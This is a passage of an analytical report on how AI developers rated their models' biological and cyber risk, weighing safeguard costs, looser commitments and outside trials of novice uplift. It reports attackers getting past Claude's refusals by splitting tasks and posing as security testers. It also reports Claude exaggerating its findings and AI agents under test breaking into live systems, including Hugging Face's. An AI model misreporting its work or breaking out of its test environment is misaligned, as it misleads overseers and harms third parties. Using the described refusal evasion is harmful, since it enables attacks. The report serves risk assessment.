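Suppose *H* is 100 and safeguards cost 15 to build and 5 to run. Before the developer has built them, the total cost is 20, so they are worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%, and a 10% chance is not enough. Once it has built them, only the running cost remains, so they are worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. A 10% chance is now enough to justify using them, even though the model and the evidence have not changed.

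Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4, because it had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in advance. The company expected them to use only moderately more computing power and to block legitimate requests only in a narrow range of traffic. Since the main work was done, using the safeguards on a model that might not need them had much less of a downside.

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent built on more than a year of work. In April, OpenAI wrote that it was investing more in safeguards because it expected models to cross the High threshold soon. It deployed some protections with o3, but because it had rated o3 below High, it did not have to produce the formal safeguards report that its framework requires for a High model. A High rating in April could have delayed o3 until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI has not said that the readiness of its safeguards affected either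 rating, but it is a plausible reason for treating two such similar models differently.

Lower costs are a better reason to apply safeguards sooner than to change a model's published rating, because readers take a rating to describe the model. The formula also suggests that developers may have built safeguards too late, because the harm *H* of a successful biological attack could be so large that safeguards were worth their full cost at a much lower *p*.

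### Do high ratings serve publicity?

A high rating can work as advertising, since it implies that a company has built something unusually powerful. A precautionary rating might be especially attractive because the company gets the attention without having to prove the capability. It can also improve the company's reputation for responsibility. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which praised OpenAI for rating the agent High without definitive evidence. Teran called the rating the kind of precaution that new technologies need, although she thought the real test would be how well the safeguards worked.

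In a comment quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak acknowledged that some people think biological risk is not real because models only provide information already available through search. People who hold that view have reason to suspect that a High rating is marketing.

A high rating leads to blocked requests, extra computing and more work for security and enforcement teams, which counts against this suspicion. OpenAI had to screen all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, and it made the screening sensitive enough that many legitimate conversations about biology would set off at least the first check. At the Critical level, the 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

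In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's willingness to delay its own work suggests that the rating was more than advertising. But the rating was not the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

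The pattern of ratings does not fit the publicity explanation very well either. OpenAI did not give o3 a High rating when it could have, though o3 was a more prominent release than many later models. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its threshold while both of its main competitors were announcing high ratings. Publicity may still influence how a company presents a rating, including how prominently it mentions its doubts, but there is less evidence that it decided the ratings themselves.

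### Looser commitments

Other critics have the opposite concern. They think developers weakened their promises as models approached the thresholds, so a high rating restricted the companies less than the original policies had suggested.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. The company said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that, since the October 2024 revision, the levels had referred only to sets of safeguards, whereas before they had also classified models. This was a real change, but Anthropic had still replaced a commitment before it was due.

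In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues noted that the company published extensive reasons for the change. They were more critical of revisions without clear reasons. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

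Several policies also let a company consider what its competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections had already created most of the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. If every company reasons this way, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while others continue with weaker protections.

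OpenAI's most visible retreat was on persuasion, which it removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would handle it through other policies. Zvi was unconvinced, and pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The removal did not affect any biology or cyber rating.

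Most of the other changes also don't directly explain the rise in ratings, because they concern what a company must do after it gives a rating. They could affect ratings indirectly, since a company gives up less by announcing a high rating if that rating no longer forces it to stop. A company can therefore weaken its commitments while rating its models more cautiously, and someone who looks only at the ratings might conclude that it had become stricter in every way.

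Timing is another reason for suspicion. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month it reported that Astra might be Critical, when its existing rules on halting development were about to matter for the first time. But it did apply the existing thresholds to Astra, which is some evidence that it wasn't changing the rules to avoid a rating. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company can weaken a public promise without weakening its internal practice, and that some early commitments may have been badly designed. Outsiders can tell these possibilities apart only if companies explain what they changed and why.

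### Has any rating come down?

No developer appears to have withdrawn a high rating from a model it had already released. Anthropic left itself that option with Claude Opus 4, but its findings about newer models were firmer.

Some apparent reductions in ratings were not actual reductions. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low in cyber soon after rating deep research Medium, but these were different models. In biology, o3 did not get the Medium rating that o1 had because that level no longer existed. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the main threshold, but Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached it either, only the lower alert threshold.

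OpenAI did not raise its older models' ratings either. When it treated ChatGPT agent as High, it still described o4-mini, which it had released alongside o3 in April, as "not a High capability model in biology". If small improvements had together taken its models past the High threshold, o3 or o4-mini might already have been very close to it or past it. OpenAI applied the more cautious standard only to ChatGPT agent.

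A precautionary rating is also difficult to reverse. A developer gives one because its tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and it would have to rule that capability out to lower the rating. Better tests might do this, but by the time they are ready, the developer has usually released a more capable model and has little reason to spend money on retesting the old one. The lack of reversals is therefore weak evidence that the precautionary ratings were correct.

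## Does evidence from outside the developers' own tests support the higher ratings?

Outside evidence supports the cyber ratings of 2026 better than the biology ratings. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models completed the main steps of producing a virus about as rarely as novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out that the models doubled novices' chances of success, so it does not show that the precautionary ratings were wrong. In cyber, the UK's AISI has seen a model complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help.

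### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, and later GPT-5, all without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

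Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues stated the goals but gave no protocols, so participants had to work out the methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a model.

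Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This means the models could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

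The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They added this analysis because completion rates were so low, and it therefore deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

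Some individual results also favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. That would normally count as significant, but Hong and colleagues compared success rates on four tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

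They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones. They do suggest that models helped people get started and progress further, even if those people still failed to finish. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

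### What the trial can and cannot rule out

In the trial, four of the 77 novices in the model group completed the core sequence, which suggests a true success rate of no more than about 13% (the upper end of an exact binomial 95% interval). Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27%. Under these conditions, then, the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a quarter of novices to do the work.

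The trial's results are much less clear about how much the models helped. They cannot rule out a difference as large as 5% of novices succeeding with the internet and 10% with a model. Most people would still fail in that case, but the model would have doubled the number of people with the skill, and a developer that cares about the added risk of an attack would want to know that.

The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is just below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk when it tested Claude Opus 4. This is mildly reassuring, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial. But Anthropic had compared scores on written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that the same limit suits both. There is no sign that the benefits multiplied across stages of the work. A gain of 1.4 times at each of three stages in a longer project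 would multiply to about 2.9, but in Hong and colleagues' model, the gain for the whole core sequence was only 1.3 times.

Participants in the trial had some advantages over a real attacker. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study outside the sessions, while a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might build automated tools around a model. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

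The trial was independent of any single developer but not of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of its two funders and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Bad advice or a lack of laboratory skill?

Developers need to know why the novices failed. Newer models that give better answers might help a great deal if the earlier models gave the novices bad advice, but they may not help much if the novices lacked manual skill.

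Hong and colleagues found evidence of both problems. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

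Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). They focused on the DNA-joining task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. A good model should be able to make this choice, because it requires only comparing sequences on a screen, with no manual skill.

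In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left only 29 people with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

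The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

(33/60) × (29/33) × (12/29) = 12/60

Fifty-five percent chose the right pieces, 88% of those people used the right method, and 41% of those who did both succeeded at the bench. Bench work had looked like a much bigger obstacle in the original analysis, because only 12 of the 56 people with apparently correct materials (21%) had succeeded.

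If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the others would have failed anyway. Of the 29 people who did have a workable plan, 17 did not succeed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

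Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back, and handle poorly written questions better. They therefore think a new trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the models' advice, not on what novices managed to do with it. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

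### A smaller trial and a laboratory robot

In an earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, the problem was instead that the task was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. The work took three days, and everyone could try twice.

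On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished, compared with one without. Even if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with o1 had finished and three without, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without. Staff gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

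Romero-Severson and colleagues called their study a pilot and did not claim a statistically significant effect. They recommended tasks that almost nobody could complete without AI, so that any benefit would be easy to see. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that such tasks can be so hard that people with AI fail too, leaving too few successes to compare.

In early sessions, the Los Alamos researchers watched people work with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. o1 did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

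A robot could bypass a novice's lack of manual skill. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The first drafts contained errors in the robot's command language, but the model fixed them after seeing the error messages. The robot then assembled the DNA successfully in all three experiments. This shows that a model's instructions can work in a laboratory when a robot carries them out. But the experiments covered only one well-known procedure, in a laboratory that already owned the robot, so a novice might still be unable to carry out a whole project this way.

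### Success on paper

The novices in written trials did far better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems that could be solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.

The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The fourfold figure is an odds ratio (4.16). The effect is still large, and the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one.

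On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists averaged 22.2%. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still outscored the assisted novices on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Models did not help novices with a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that described the method, and suspected that the models had little to add because participants only had to read the paper, not do the hard work of finding it. If so, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and a developer that tests people who already have that source will underestimate the model.

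In many of the tests, models working alone beat the novices who were using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the novices' 25.3%. Exceptions included Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Hindustan Times compared the novices' 28% on the VCT with 55% to 61% for models alone, but those models were newer than the ones the novices used, so that gap partly reflects a year of progress.

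Novices got less help from the models than they could have because they didn't trust them enough. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models' suggestions tended to do better. But novices usually can't tell when deferring will help, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, following the models often meant using the wrong DNA.

The sample was small relative to the number of tests. Ten people without a science background did most of the written and multiple-choice work, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding and design problems, usually one each. The results therefore depend heavily on how those ten people used the models.

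Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the people with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, so it may include some who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

These trials provide little evidence about trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university-level training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhDs. The trial is useful for comparison, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's rating because Anthropic ran it, and it doesn't show what would happen in a laboratory because the biologists produced written protocols.

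### How both results can be true

| Trial | People | Task | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer | About 17% of answers | About 5% of answers |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Making bacteria produce proinsulin | 4 of 5 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Core steps of producing a virus | 5.2% of people | 6.6% of people |

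Models can score well on written tests even when novices using them fail in the laboratory, because a written test covers only the part of the work that models do best. In a written test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, novices had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to tell the model, and recognise whether the answer made sense. About 40% of the novices given access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could read images.

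Errors also matter more in a laboratory than on a test. Someone who answers only a third of the questions correctly still gets a third of the marks, but doing only a third of a laboratory procedure correctly produces no usable result. A model can therefore raise test scores substantially before it has much effect on how many people finish an experiment.

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 concern helping people finish such work, rather than helping them answer questions. The laboratory trials are much closer to this than the written trials, though they did not include obtaining the materials or using the product.

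But neither threshold requires most novices to succeed. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, it would triple the number of capable people, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' would almost certainly fail to detect it. The low success rates in the lab are therefore evidence that models don't make weapons work easy, but weaker evidence that the models were below the thresholds.

### A network attack from start to finish

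In cyber, an outside tester can have a model attempt an entire simulated attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later version did so in six of ten in May.

AISI could interpret this result without a comparison group because the model did the work itself and could not have got through 32 linked steps by luck. One complete run is therefore enough to show that the ability exists. Laboratory studies of novices need a comparison group because some novices can complete a task with only the internet, so researchers have to work out what the model added.

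Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. But an attacker who could keep trying would not need a high success rate. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 83%.

An attacker might not get five attempts on a real network, because failed attempts can alert its defenders. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system, but OpenAI's High threshold refers to reasonably well-defended targets. The model was also Anthropic's, so the results support the view that leading models had reached this general level but do not directly test any OpenAI rating.

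### Attacks in the real world

Real attacks involve real defenders, but outsiders seldom see enough of them to judge what a model contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be a security company testing its defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions.

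Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that companies usually share after an attack so that others can look for the same group in their own systems. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had relied on widely available hacking tools, and questioned how much the AI had done alone. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work.

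The doubts are more about how automated the attack was than about whether it happened. "80% to 90% of the work" could mean the AI did nearly everything that mattered, or that it did a lot of routine scanning while people handled the difficult parts. Only the first would be close to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in the same month, and Anthropic's account gives some reason to think the danger was nearer than that rating suggested. However, the account is not independent evidence, because Anthropic made the model used in the attack and also investigated the attack.

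In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested reached real systems outside their test environments, which showed that models could sometimes break into live systems without an attacker directing them.

Biology has no comparable record of completed attacks. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had repeatedly shut down attempts to misuse its models, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. The report is evidence that some people may want such help, but it does not show that the models would have given them enough to succeed.

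### Which ratings does the outside evidence support?

| Rating | Closest outside evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, precautionary ratings of 2025 | Hong and colleagues' trial, with models of that period | Doubt about whether models help novices at the bench |
| Biology, firmer findings of autumn 2026 | Written tests and the analysis of old transcripts | Better advice, but not yet more success at the bench |
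| Cyber, High from February 2026 | AISI's simulated network and reports of real attacks | Models that can automate attacks, at least where defences are weak |
| Cyber, Critical from September 2026 | Irregular's tests and flaws that Mozilla confirmed | Models that find serious unknown flaws in real software |

When developers raised their biology ratings as a precaution, they claimed only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. The outside evidence supports that claim, since an eight-week study with 153 participants did not rule out the capability either. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the models of 2025 gave novices significant help towards a weapon.

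By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were making that stronger claim about Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2. The transcript analysis makes their claim more plausible because it identifies specific mistakes that newer models have stopped making. But the laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year older, so outsiders have not confirmed that the better advice leads to more successful experiments.

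The High ratings in cyber have better outside support, although OpenAI first gave them as a precaution. Outside evidence for the Critical rating is weaker because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and outsiders cannot yet reproduce the two successful attacks that OpenAI reported.

Biology ratings may always take longer to check. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that nobody could run such trials for every release. They suggested running a few large ones to find exactly where a model helps or misleads people, then turning those steps into tests that are easy to repeat. One such test could cover choosing DNA pieces, a step at which 27 people failed in 2025.
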